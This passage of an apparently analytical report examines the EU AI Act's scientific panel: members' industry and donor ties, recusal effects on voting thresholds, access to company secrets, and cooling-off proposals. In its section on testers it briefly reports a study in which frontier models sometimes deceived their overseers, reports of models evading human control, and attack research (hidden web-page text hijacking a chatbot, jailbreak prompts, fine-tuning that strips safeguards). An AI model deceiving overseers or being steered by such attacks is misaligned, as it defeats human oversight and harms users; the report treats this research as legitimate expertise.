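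| Organisation that tests models or researches AI safety | Mazeika | Gleave, Hilton, Hobbhahn, Stix, Wijk | 6 |
| Think tank | | Anderljung, Moës, Nelson | 3 |
| Not placed | | | 26 |

Of the 34 members in the table, 25 work at universities or research institutes. That fits the Commission's description, but for most of the 60 members to be academics, at least six of the 26 members not listed must be academics too. Nobody in the table works for a company that sells AI models.

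Eight of the 16 members in the first column have more than one post, but the table counts each of them once. The second post can matter more for independence than the first. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and co-president of LawZero, which depends on donations and grants. Javier Del Ser works at the University of the Basque Country and at TECNALIA, a Spanish research centre that earns part of its income from company projects. Maarten de Rijke has a chair in Amsterdam and a post at the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence, a Dutch network in which companies help to pay for university laboratories. Few of those companies build frontier models, but many use AI under their own names, which makes them providers under the Act's broad definition.

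The six people at testing and safety organisations belong to the group Zenner most wanted to see. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and has led it since, and Charlotte Stix has run its governance work. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, an American non-profit that studies how AI systems fail under attack, and Jacob Hilton has worked at the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of keeping AI systems under control. Mantas Mazeika joined CAIS as a research scientist in 2024. Two more members, Michael Chen and Tom David, may also work for evaluators, but their names are too common to match to an employer without their biographies.

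### The chair and the clusters

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh has worked at Cambridge for more than a decade on the risks of advanced technology, and was the first executive director of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Moës, an economist, has led The Future Society, a think tank that argued for binding duties on general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating the Act. Both know the policy debate well, and neither is known mainly for testing models. This suits the job because the chair organises the panel's work and other members can do the testing.

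Three panel members, including the chair, work at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The University of Cambridge identifies two others, Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, as former members of the centre. The centre has therefore employed or hosted five of the 60 experts.

Some other members also share an institution. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced three members, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, although Jin also has a post in Toronto. Metro reported that both Czech members, Ivan Zelinka and Jana Nowaková, come from the same faculty in Ostrava. Hobbhahn and Stix are colleagues who co-wrote a 2025 Apollo report on the risks of models that companies use internally before release, a subject close to the AI Office's first case.

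Clusters of this size cannot control the panel's formal decisions. A qualified alert needs 31 supporters and a request for company documents needs 20, so even the five people with Cambridge ties would have to persuade many others. But most tasks need only a rapporteur and two contributors, and three colleagues could fill all those places. The regulation limits the number of members per country but not per institution. The Commission may also consult the chair before appointing a rapporteur, and he could be asked about a close colleague.

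When panel members are clustered in one place, an agreement signed by a single institution can also raise the same conflict-of-interest question for several of them. If a frontier company gave the Cambridge centre a large grant, three members, including the chair, would have to consider declaring it. In Tübingen, the Max Planck institute is a founding member of Cyber Valley, a research alliance whose industrial partners include Amazon, which sells its own general-purpose models. The partnership doesn't show that any of the three panel members there has received money from Amazon, and Jin does much of her work elsewhere.

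The less visible effect is that people who trained together may share assumptions, as critics of the UN panel's brief complained. The risk is smaller on the EU panel, which has lawyers, a philosopher of technology and an economist as well as machine-learning researchers. But a task on loss of control would probably draw on a few people who have long known one another.

Some concentration was probably unavoidable, because few places in Europe have studied the risks of general-purpose models long enough to produce published experts. Capping members by nationality but not by institution makes sense if the Commission wanted the strongest candidates, though it could have limited each task to one member per institution without losing expertise.

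### Members who have worked for developers or tested models with them

Twelve of the members, or one in five, have a documented link to a developer through a past job, an invitation to test a model or an employer that tests models.

| Kind of link | Members | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Past work at a developer | Abdelnabi | Published research on attacks against language models as a Microsoft researcher |
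| | Brundage | Worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 |
| | Hilton | Worked at OpenAI, where he helped to develop InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT |
| | Lukošiūtė | Co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 research on testing models |
| | Tuyls | Led research on games and multi-agent systems at DeepMind |
| Tested a model for its developer | Hernández-Orallo, Mazeika, Wisakanto | OpenAI thanked them in its GPT-4 report for testing the model before release |
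| Employer tests models, often with developers' help | Gleave, Hobbhahn, Stix, Wijk | Published work at FAR.AI, Apollo Research or METR |

None of these links breaks the ban on current jobs and contracts, and the Commission evidently did not always disqualify former employees because of their confidentiality agreements.

Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI is the most recent with a known date. He left less than eleven months before the call closed, so even a one-year cooling-off period would have excluded him. He said at the time that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the company. Hilton left about a year and a half before Brundage and would have qualified under a two-year rule. A cooling-off period would therefore have deprived the panel of at least one person with recent inside knowledge, though Brundage worked more on policy than on running tests.

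Hilton's history shows that ties to an employer can outlast the job. In May 2024 he wrote that when he left OpenAI he had signed an agreement not to criticise it, to keep his vested shares, and that the company had since released him from it. The agreement therefore no longer matters for his independence, but the shares might. If he still owned more than EUR 10,000 of them when he applied, he had to list them under investments. Outsiders cannot tell from a past job whether a former employee kept, sold or never had shares.

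The three GPT-4 testers were among the outside experts who received early versions of the model from OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2022. OpenAI published the results, with the testers' names, in March 2023. Its report stated that taking part did not imply support for the company's plans or policies. The work falls within the five years that the form covers, and if OpenAI paid for it, it would count as consultancy. It is also the experience that the panel needs, since few outsiders had tested a frontier model before its release.

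Neither a past job or test nor a declared interest is evidence of bias. Former insiders can be a company's toughest critics. In June 2024 Hilton was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to drop agreements that stop staff from criticising them over risks. Bengio endorsed the letter. A company that Hilton examined might also challenge his impartiality by arguing that he was too hostile.

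Readers who count ties should therefore treat the total only as a measure of how much officials had to assess.

### Money from philanthropies with company holdings

Donations are harder to trace than jobs because they usually go to an organisation rather than to the expert. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor invested early in Anthropic, has funded Apollo Research, FAR.AI, CAIS and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank in Oxford where Markus Anderljung has worked. Open Philanthropy also supported LawZero when Bengio launched it in 2025. Six members, Anderljung, Bengio, Gleave, Hobbhahn, Mazeika and Stix, have worked for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

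LawZero's first donors also included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn has given much of his money to work on the dangers of AI and has called for a pause in the development of more capable systems, so his donations seem unlikely to be an attempt to protect his investment. Even so, a lawyer for one of Anthropic's rivals could point out that a panel member's organisation received money from an Anthropic shareholder.

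This tie is weak and the hardest to avoid. For years governments spent little on testing advanced models, while a few rich donors, some of whom had invested early in AI companies, spent a good deal. If the Commission had refused everyone whose employer took such donations, it would have lost most of the testing organisations in the table. The donors are more likely to influence which problems the field studies than how a panel member judges one company's files. For example, Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks helps explain why Europe has several organisations that study scheming.

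Mazeika's case shows that a company can also be linked to an expert without paying him. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, has been an adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which develops the Grok models. That role does not give Mazeika a contract with xAI, but officials deciding whether he could examine Grok would have to ask whether he might hesitate to criticise a company that his director advises. The form has no question about an employer's other advisory posts, so the link would appear only if Mazeika listed it under the last heading.

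### Who has tested frontier models

According to the public record, at least 12 of the 60 members have hands-on experience testing a model that was among the leading ones at the time: Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Fritz, Gleave, Hernández-Orallo, Hilton, Hobbhahn, Lukošiūtė, Mazeika, Paleka, Wijk and Wisakanto. Other members have run benchmarks, and a fuller count would be higher.

Several appointees have tested how models behave with little human direction. Hobbhahn was the senior author of a December 2024 Apollo study that gave frontier models a goal and put them in situations where deceiving their overseers would help them reach it. Several models, including OpenAI's o1, sometimes deceived them. Wijk was lead author of RE-Bench, a METR test that compares AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. With a two-hour limit, the best agents scored four times as high as the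 humans, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high. In October, the panel discussed recursive self-improvement, which would depend on the kind of ability RE-Bench measures.

Others specialise in attacking AI systems. Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz helped to show in 2023 that text hidden in a web page could take control of a chatbot that read it, and demonstrated the method on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Andriushchenko's group found in 2024 that simple, adapted prompts could get the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic to answer harmful requests. Daniel Paleka was among the researchers who recovered part of the inner workings of commercial OpenAI models by sending them ordinary queries, at a cost of less than $20 for the smaller ones. Gleave's team found in 2023 that OpenAI customers allowed to train GPT-4 further could remove its core safeguards with as few as 15 harmful examples.

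The remaining testers have mostly built new tests. CAIS credits Mazeika with work on WMDP, a benchmark of several thousand multiple-choice questions that measures knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Its questions ask about related knowledge because a direct test would publish dangerous facts. Hilton co-wrote TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Kamilė Lukošiūtė worked at Anthropic on a method that uses one model to write test questions for another. It produced 154 sets of questions.

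Nine of the 12 testers have a link in the table above. The other three are Andriushchenko, Fritz and Paleka, though Paleka's best-known study included several researchers from Google DeepMind. Co-authorship doesn't amount to payment, and the declarations may reveal other ties or more testers without any. Still, on the available evidence, most of the panel's visible testing experience comes from people who gained it through work connected with the companies.

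Zenner wrote before the appointments that the best experts in AI often have "touchpoints with industry", such as research grants, testing contracts or policy work. He thought this "need not be a problem" if the panel has a decent number of members without such ties and is impartial as a group. The panel probably meets this standard. Forty-eight members have no link in the table, and even if half of them turned out to have one, 24 would still have none.

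It would not be enough under the Court of Justice's stricter standard in the D & A Pharma case, which applies to each expert involved. The number of independent members available for a particular task therefore matters more than the number on the whole panel.

### Which tasks depend on members with ties

The AI Office's first case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the testers have some link to one of them. Hilton used to work for OpenAI and Lukošiūtė for Anthropic. Abdelnabi used to work for Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI. Hernández-Orallo, Mazeika and Wisakanto tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. Hobbhahn's organisation has worked with OpenAI on training models, Gleave's has tested OpenAI's models, and Wijk's relies on developers for access. If officials excluded all of these people, only Andriushchenko, Fritz and Paleka would remain.

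Three people are exactly enough for a rapporteur and two contributors. But these three have published on attacks on models by outsiders, whereas the AI Office needs to know whether developers contained their own models properly. The skills overlap, since someone good at breaking safeguards knows where to look for weak ones. None of the three has publicly reported investigating an incident inside a company. METR has, so Wijk's connection to it makes him more useful for the case, but it also ties him to an organisation whose access the companies can withdraw.

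Excluding every member with any link to these companies would be excessive. A month's work on GPT-4 in 2022 is a weak reason to doubt someone's judgement of an incident in 2026, and Gleave's team exposed a flaw that was unwelcome to OpenAI. The Commission could reasonably keep each company's former employees away from its replies and let the other members take part. That would leave the Commission with about ten testers, depending on how it treated the two whose employers work most closely with OpenAI and Anthropic.

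Dependence varies between the call's eight areas:

- **Evaluation.** The panel has many academics who study tests and measurement, including Lorenzo Pacchiardi at Cambridge. It could do most of this work without members who have links to developers.
- **Emergent risks such as deception and loss of control.** Hobbhahn, Stix and Wijk are among the best-known specialists, and all three have worked for evaluators that need the companies' cooperation. Bengio has no such link, but his work at LawZero is on designing safer systems.
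- **Biological risks.** Jassi Pannu has worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Cassidy Nelson at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Neither has a visible link to a developer, though the Johns Hopkins centre has received large grants from Open Philanthropy.
- **Providers' own security.** Outsiders such as Paleka have studied how attackers can copy parts of a model, but knowledge of how a company guards its weights mostly comes from having worked there.
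- **Computing power.** Anderljung, Bengio and Brundage were among the co-authors of a 2024 paper on regulating AI through control of computing power, which Brundage helped to write while he worked at OpenAI.
- **Manipulation and social harms.** Judith Simon, a philosopher, and Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies the spread of misinformation, work at universities, and companies have less of a lead in their fields.

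The list gives the areas where the panel would lose most if officials applied a strict rule. It leaves out cyber attacks and ways to reduce risk, which several of the attack specialists also cover. Emergent risks would be the worst affected. They are also the subject of the first case and, according to the European Commission's descriptions, of one of the panel's five initial projects. Members without industry links could do most of the work on manipulation.

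The links to evaluators raise a second question of impartiality, largely separate from ties to providers. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, to help regulators spot signs of models evading human control. METR's staff on the panel would therefore advise an office that also pays their employer. Organisations such as METR and Apollo also stand to gain work if the panel recommends that companies commission more external testing. That recommendation may still be right, and most independent experts on AI safety would probably support it. But a company that resisted it could fairly point to the evaluators' interest, which the ban on ties to providers does not cover.

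### Members who wrote the code of practice

Four members helped to write the rules that the panel may now have to apply. Under the Act, independent experts drafted a code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can sign to show how they meet their duties. Bengio chaired the working group on reducing systemic risks, and Matthias Samwald chaired the one on assessing them. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance, and Céline Castets-Renard was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. The Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

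Zenner credited much of the code's adoption to its vice-chairs, who he said brought hands-on expertise and put in "countless hours". He wanted more people like them on the panel, and two of the vice-chairs were appointed. They know what the drafters meant by each commitment and what companies said about it during the negotiations, which should help the AI Office judge whether a company has complied.

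The appointments also carry a small risk, because the drafters would have a reason to defend their own work if a company argued that a commitment in the code was unworkable or unclear. Meta could also object that they had already taken a position on rules it rejected. These objections are weak, because the drafters had no financial stake in the outcome and the code went through several rounds of public comment. They would be stronger if a drafter were rapporteur on a task that reviewed the code itself, but the Commission could easily avoid this because the panel has 56 other members.

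The four drafters also show how few people the EU turns to for this work. Bengio has chaired a working group of the code, sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN's and led the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Each role has its own procedure for declaring interests. When one person advises several public bodies on the same question, the bodies can appear to confirm each other's advice independently, even though it comes partly from that person. The panel should acknowledge the overlap when it cites those bodies' work.

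### Reactions to the appointments

The published reactions came mainly from members' employers, who were pleased. ELLIS presented the ten appointments as evidence of its researchers' standing, and Metro quoted the rector in Ostrava, who called them a significant success for the university and Czech science. CAIS wrote that the panel's mandate fitted its own mission of turning safety research into the structures that govern AI. An organisation with that aim has a cause to advance, even if it has nothing to sell, and research institutes and campaign groups also have views about what the panel should conclude.

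There is no known published criticism of the membership. ICCL, which wanted every conflict of interest eliminated, would presumably object to several of the links described here. The lack of criticism may mean that critics found the list acceptable, or equally that few people outside the field recognised the names or opened the declarations, which the Commission keeps out of search results.

The criticism of conflicts of interest in June was about a different appointment. Bluewin's *New EU AI advisor* reported that the Commission had made Jim Hagemann Snabe its first special representative for AI, to advise President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen until the end of March 2027. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which had lobbied for the AI Act to exempt industry from stricter rules and earns money from data centre construction. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European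 Parliament, called the choice problematic, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory said it was hard to imagine a more obvious conflict.

The Commission replied that it would take specific precautions against a conflict, but a spokesperson declined to describe them, citing data protection. The panel's rules are stricter. Its ban would have excluded Snabe if Siemens counted as a provider, which it probably does because it sells AI systems under its own name. Panel members also have to publish their interests. But the Commission doesn't publish the restrictions it places on panel members either, and those matter most. Someone who distrusts its handling of Snabe therefore has little reason to trust its unpublished decisions about the panel.

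The dispute over the UN panel's donors is more relevant to the EU's panel because Bengio belongs to both. But Ahmed's allegation didn't concern the EU's panel, and it would be unfair to apply it to Bengio's work there just because he co-chairs the UN panel.

There is no sign that any member has resigned. The Commission's list still had 60 names when it updated the page on 5 November, including everyone whose employer had announced their appointment in June. However, the Commission can fill a vacant seat from the reserve list, so the total could stay at 60 even if someone had left. It doesn't publish a record of changes, so checking for departures would require comparing the current list with a copy saved in June.

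## How conflicts are handled when the panel works and votes

An expert's ties can matter again each time the panel takes on a task, votes or reads a company's documents. The European Commission's implementing regulation covers these situations in separate articles, none of which uses the word "recusal" (standing aside because of a conflict of interest). The regulation leaves much of the detail to rules of procedure, which the panel must agree with its Secretariat, made up of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's in-house science service).

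### From assignment to advice

Suppose the AI Office wants advice on whether a company's new model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Under Article 7, the Commission chooses members for the task, normally a rapporteur and two contributors, after consulting the chair. It must consider their expertise, availability and "possible conflicts of interest and security concerns". Because a conflict is only one of several factors, a member with a tie to the company could still get the task if nobody else had the skill. Officials must consult members before choosing, and members can express interest. The most eager volunteers may include people with strong views on the company or a stake in one of its rivals.

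Article 6 makes the Secretariat responsible for identifying and managing conflicts. The AI Office is half of the Secretariat, so the officials who judge whether a member's tie is a conflict may also be waiting for her advice. The Joint Research Centre, the other half, has less at stake in any one case, but the regulation does not divide the work between the two.

The regulation is inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur. Article 7(2) gives the task to the Commission, Article 15(2) to the Secretariat, and recital 6 to the chair and the Secretariat together. Commission staff are involved in every version, but the chair advises in one and decides jointly in another. This matters if the chair has a tie to the company or is a close colleague of the likely rapporteur. The regulation has no rule for replacing the chair in the consultation, though the vice-chair would be an obvious substitute.

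If a member's circumstances change during a task, for instance because her university accepts a grant from the company, she must update her declaration of interests. Article 7(3) also requires members to notify the Commission if they can no longer perform a task effectively, so that it can appoint someone else. That wording suits illness better than a conflict, because a member with a conflict may feel able to do the work.

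The checks are weakest for work that members start themselves. Article 7(2) lets them begin preparing a qualified alert "at any time", without an assignment from the Commission. Nobody has to assess their interests before they start, although the Secretariat's general duty to manage conflicts still applies. A member with shares in one company could therefore draft an alert about a competitor before officials had considered the conflict, though a majority of the panel would still have to agree to send it.

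If the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, Article 7(4) requires it to assess whether this could affect her impartiality in a panel task she already has. If it could, she keeps the evaluation and another member takes over the task. For example, a member advising on whether a model is dangerous would have to hand over that task if testing the same model might bias her advice.

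The article covers only members the Commission appoints as evaluators, and only the tasks they have at the time. It doesn't prevent an evaluator from voting on an alert that relies on her own test results, although officials could consider the evaluation before giving her new work. It also doesn't cover contracts with a member's employer, such as the one the Commission reportedly has with METR.

If an alert leads the AI Office to act against a provider, Article 19(4) requires the Secretariat to appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. These could be the same people who drafted the alert, who would know the evidence best but would also have a reason to defend their own conclusions. Choosing at least one new person would reduce the risk of bias without losing the drafters' knowledge.

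The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, apart from confidential material, but Article 12 does not require it to name the rapporteur and contributors. A reader could therefore look up all 60 declarations of interests and still not know which ones belong to the people who worked on the opinion.

### What standing aside does to a vote

An alert needs 31 supporters and a request for company documents needs 20. Both thresholds are based on the full panel, including members who are absent or have stood aside, so standing aside has the same effect as voting against.

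The table shows how recusals raise the share of the remaining members who must agree.

| Members who stand aside | Members left to vote | Share needed for an alert (31 votes) | Share needed for a document request (20 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52% | 33% |
| 15 | 45 | 69% | 44% |
| 20 | 40 | 78% | 50% |
| 29 | 31 | 100% | 65% |
| 30 | 30 | Impossible | 67% |
| 40 | 20 | Impossible | 100% |

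With 15 recusals, 15 other members can stop an alert by voting against it, abstaining or missing the vote. Without recusals, it would take 30. Members serve part-time, so some will miss votes anyway.

Twelve panel members have a documented link to a developer. Two others, Anderljung and Bengio, have worked for organisations supported by Open Philanthropy, whose main donor invested early in Anthropic. If a strict rule made all 14 stand aside from an alert about an Anthropic model, the alert would need support from 31 of the remaining 46 members, or 67%, which is difficult but possible. The published declarations may show more ties, but 30 recusals on one company, which would make an alert impossible, seem unlikely.

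A strict rule that required recusal for any grant to a member's department would also give companies an incentive to fund many departments, because each recusal would make an alert about them harder to pass. Sixteen more recusals, added to the 14, would make an alert impossible. There is no evidence that any company has tried this, and it would be conspicuous, but the voting rule should not reward it.

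The panel's rules of procedure cannot safely solve the problem. Article 8 requires them to cover voting, and Article 18(1) lets the panel add "more specific procedures" for alerts. But Article 18(1) also sets a majority of the members as the minimum, and the panel cannot override the regulation. A recused expert keeps her seat, so it is hard to argue that she is not a "member" for that vote. When EU legislators want to leave non-participants out of the count, they can do so explicitly. For example, Article 238(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union counts only the participating states in Council votes where some countries do not take part.

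The Commission could amend the regulation in the same way. With 15 recusals, an alert would then need 23 of 45 votes, and a document request would need 15. But with 30 recusals, as few as 16 people, just over a quarter of the panel, could issue an alert. Recital 10 justifies the majority requirement by the possible consequences for the provider, so a rule that leaves recused members out of the count would also need to set a minimum number of votes.

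Article 8 also mentions a silence procedure, in which members who do not object to a circulated proposal by a deadline count as agreeing. A recused member who said nothing would then count as a supporter unless the rules excluded her. A company might also dispute whether 31 silent members had taken the "decision" that Article 18 requires. An explicit vote would therefore be safer for alerts.

One compromise is to apply strict conflict rules to the members who draft an alert and more lenient ones to those who vote on it. The three drafters have the most influence, and replacing them does not change the voting base. A member whose only tie is a month of testing for the company in 2022 could still vote. This would keep it possible to pass an alert, but it carries a legal risk, because in the D & A Pharma case one expert's conflict was enough to cast doubt on the procedure.

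Even if the panel were completely deadlocked, the Commission could still act by requesting information from a provider under its own powers, as it did in August 2026. Strict recusal would mainly limit the panel's ability to press the AI Office to act when the Office is reluctant, which is when an independent warning would be most useful.

### Who sees company secrets

The rapporteur and the two contributors read company documents through a secure system that the AI Office must provide, and the office can give them more time for a good reason. Restricting access to three people protects the company, but it also gives those three more influence. If an alert relies on the documents, at least 28 of its 31 supporters will not have seen them and will have to trust the readers' account. Conflicts matter more in this group than anywhere else on the panel, because a biased reader could leave out an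 important detail and most of the panel would have no way to notice.

Under Article 13, every member signs a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive information. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these duties. Under Article 17, the rapporteur must also declare how the group will use and protect the documents. Under Recital 12, all the requesting members, including the contributors, should do this, but Article 17 requires it only from the rapporteur.

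Neither declaration requires members to confirm again that they have no tie to the company or its competitors. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality based on the rapporteur's submission. It could treat a rapporteur's tie to a competitor as such a risk, but only if the submission revealed it. A one-line update on conflicts from each of the three readers would close this gap with almost no effort.

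Article 17 applies only to information that the Commission requests after the panel has asked for assistance. The AI Office's own requests to OpenAI and Anthropic probably fall outside it, even though the panel contributed questions. If so, the article's limits on who may read the replies, and for how long, would not apply automatically when officials share them with panel members, though the general duty of confidentiality would. The AI Office would have good reason to follow Article 17 voluntarily, because the replies may describe security weaknesses.

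### Work for a provider after the term

A rapporteur could spend three months reading how one frontier company contains its models, then join a competitor when her term ends. Professional secrecy would still bind her, but she couldn't forget which safeguards failed, and she might steer her new employer away from the same mistakes without quoting a document. The first company would find this very hard to prove. The sanction in Article 13 is dismissal from the panel, which has no effect on someone who has already left.

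AI Office officials face stricter rules on later jobs than panel members do. Under Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations, former officials must tell their institution about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid a job related to their last three years of work if the job could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. Panel members have no comparable duty, although they may read equally sensitive material.

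The lack of a cooling-off period could also reduce the information the panel gets. A company that expects a panel member who reads its documents to join a rival has a reason to contest requests or supply as little as the law permits. The Commission could address this without a general ban by asking rapporteurs to include a short waiting period in the safeguards they describe under Article 17, covering only jobs at the company concerned and its direct competitors. Some members might decline these terms, but they could still do work that does not involve confidential documents.

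### Dependence on the Commission

Article 68(4) of the Act, in the copy on euaiact.com, bars members from taking instructions from anyone. The implementing regulation nevertheless gives the Commission a good deal of indirect influence:

- It appoints the members and decides whether to renew their two-year terms, with no published criteria for renewal.
- It appoints the chair and vice-chair, although the panel recommends them by majority.
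- It assigns tasks and may dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality.
- Its staff in the Secretariat propose the rules of procedure and must agree to the final version.
- Its AI Office can refuse the panel's requests for company documents and close its alerts.

Some of the Commission's influence over the panel is unavoidable, because the panel exists to support the AI Office and only the Commission can legally act against a provider. Most members have careers elsewhere, so they do not need the Commission's approval to make a living. The Commission's influence matters most if the panel wants action against a company and the Commission would rather avoid it. The Commission has other interests to weigh, including its hopes for a global AI agreement with the United States, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November.

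The AI Office is more accountable for refusing document requests than for closing alerts. It must give the panel reasons for any refusal and report regularly to the European Artificial Intelligence Board on the requests it receives and its decisions. Article 19 imposes neither duty for closed alerts. The AI Office has to inform the Board only before it launches measures, so it could close an alert backed by 31 experts without telling the member states. Extending the reporting duty to closed alerts would be a simple improvement.

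The regulation also sets no voting threshold for withdrawing or changing an alert, although Article 18 requires the AI Office's secure interface to allow both. A rapporteur under pressure from a company or from officials should not be able to cancel alone an alert that a majority approved. The rules of procedure could require the same majority to withdraw an alert as to send it.

Hearings depend less on the AI Office's goodwill. If three members ask, the chair may request a hearing with stakeholders, and the Secretariat must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. The panel could use a hearing to question a company, its critics and outside testers in public, but it could not force any of them to attend and would still rely on the Secretariat to organise it.

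Pay gives the Commission further influence over what the panel works on. Under Article 9, rapporteurs and contributors are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests. The regulation entitles them to this payment, whereas CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation* described the call as offering only that experts "may be compensated". Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative get no fee, nor do the other members who must read the draft and vote on it. The Commission reimburses travel, and subsistence where the Secretariat considers it appropriate.

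An alert about a frontier model could take weeks of work. A professor would have to fit this around her teaching, while a researcher at a well-funded testing organisation might do it in working hours. The people most able to work unpaid may therefore be those whose employers rely on AI companies for access, or on donors who have invested in those companies. Paying members for their work on any alert that reached a vote, whatever the result, would make the panel less dependent on such people without rewarding members for accusing companies.

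Alessandro Abate's second role raises the question of independence from the Commission more directly. In late July 2026 the Commission announced that the AI Office had appointed him its lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. His department at the University of Oxford described the job in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* as supporting the scientific assessment of general-purpose models, along with work on innovation, testing and evaluation. The Commission still listed him as a panel member on 5 November.

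The list may be out of date. If it is correct, Abate could vote on an alert as a panel member and then advise the AI Office on whether to accept it. The European Commission advertised the post as a temporary staff job in *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so its holder would be employed by the institution the panel advises. Abate's terms may differ, since Oxford still describes him as a professor. The ban on ties does not cover this because it concerns AI providers, and the appointment gives no reason to think he would favour a company. But the Commission should either confirm that he has left the panel or explain which panel decisions he stands aside from.

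### The first six months in practice

By late November 2026 the panel had held two regular meetings and a special one, but there were no published rules of procedure. In early November the European Commission's page on the panel linked to the confidentiality and commitment declarations that members sign before starting work, but not to any rules. The Commission's account of the 23 November meeting did not mention the panel adopting any. The panel may have adopted rules that the Secretariat has yet to publish, although Article 12 requires publication "without undue delay".

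Two related bodies had made more visible progress than the panel. The advisory forum adopted its rules at its second meeting on 16 November, according to Uuk. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that the Board endorsed new rules two days later. The panel's rules matter more for conflicts of interest, because only the panel can issue alerts and request company documents. Without those rules, it has no public procedure for deciding who should stand aside.

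There are no published minutes, and Article 12 does not require them. The Commission's short news reports do not cover votes, attendance by name or recusals. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the panel handled conflicts in its first piece of enforcement work, when it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. They cannot tell whether the three panel members who used to work for these companies took part.

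The risk at that stage was modest. Any member could suggest a question that a colleague had left out, and the AI Office decided what to send. Former employees may have been the most useful contributors, since they know what records a company is likely to keep. The questions still served a purpose. Virkkunen said that the Commission lacked an overall picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission sent the questions on 6 November. They also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

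Reading companies' replies requires stricter conflict rules, because a lenient reader could accept an incomplete answer. At a minimum, former employees should not assess their old company's replies, and the Secretariat should publish the assessors' names, which it could do without disclosing anything the companies wrote.

The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, is also in a delicate position. The Future Society, the think tank he has led, joined an open letter in November urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the AI Act. According to Uuk's summary, the letter's demands included following up the Commission's information requests with stronger measures, up to fines and removal from the market. If Moës still works at the think tank, his employer has publicly pressed for tougher action in a process on which he advises.

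This gives him no financial interest in the outcome, and a think tank's policy doesn't prove how he would judge a particular company's evidence. But the call's definition of a conflict includes what others could reasonably see as one, and lawyers for OpenAI or Anthropic could use the letter to question his impartiality. He could stand aside from assessing the two companies' replies and still do the rest of his work as vice-chair.

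## Other ways to get the expertise without the dependence

When a member stands aside from a task, the panel loses some of the skill the Commission appointed her for. The Commission could instead screen individuals more strictly, accept some industry ties if the panel as a whole balances them, hear industry experts without giving them seats, build up public testing staff, or grade independence on a scale. It already does most of these in part.

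### A cooling-off period and a ban on shares

The Future of Life Institute has made the most detailed proposal for a stricter personal test. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) sets out rules for the experts the Commission appoints to test models on its behalf. The proposal does not cover the panel, but the Act holds both groups to the same standard of independence, so the Commission could apply most of the rules to panel members.

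Under these rules, an evaluator could have no current ties to any provider of general-purpose models. Ties would include research funding, arrangements for computing power, seats on advisory boards, dependence through an employer, and the current interests of close family. For 12 months after the appointment, the evaluator could not take a job with a provider or form other ties to one.

Past ties would not count until 2 August 2028. After that, a conflict with any provider in the 12 months before appointment would automatically exclude an expert. An older tie, up to three years back, would count only if it was to the company whose model the expert was to test, and it would not always disqualify her.

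Uuk supported this by comparing two other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked in the drug industry in the previous three years, and its rules also cover unpaid advisory roles and company-organised lectures. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests from the past five years, including investments and research funding.

A cooling-off period would deprive the panel of less expertise than its critics might fear. A 12-month rule counted from the panel's appointment would not have excluded Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI about 19 months earlier, but a three-year rule counted from the application deadline would have excluded both him and Jacob Hilton.

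The ban on current ties would deprive the panel of far more expertise, because it could exclude the people who know most about testing models from outside. It would exclude Gleave, Hobbhahn, Stix and Wijk if they still work for testing organisations that receive computing credit from a developer. It could also exclude professors whose laboratories receive company grants.

The panel would lose less expertise under a ban on shares, because an expert who sells her shares keeps her knowledge. The institute's proposal does not mention shares by name, but the Commission's first draft of the panel's rules would have covered them. The main difficulty is that former employees of a private company can often sell only when the company allows it. The Commission could give them time to sell, or let an independent trustee hold the shares during the term. The ban would also need to exempt broad investment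 funds, or it would exclude many people with ordinary savings.

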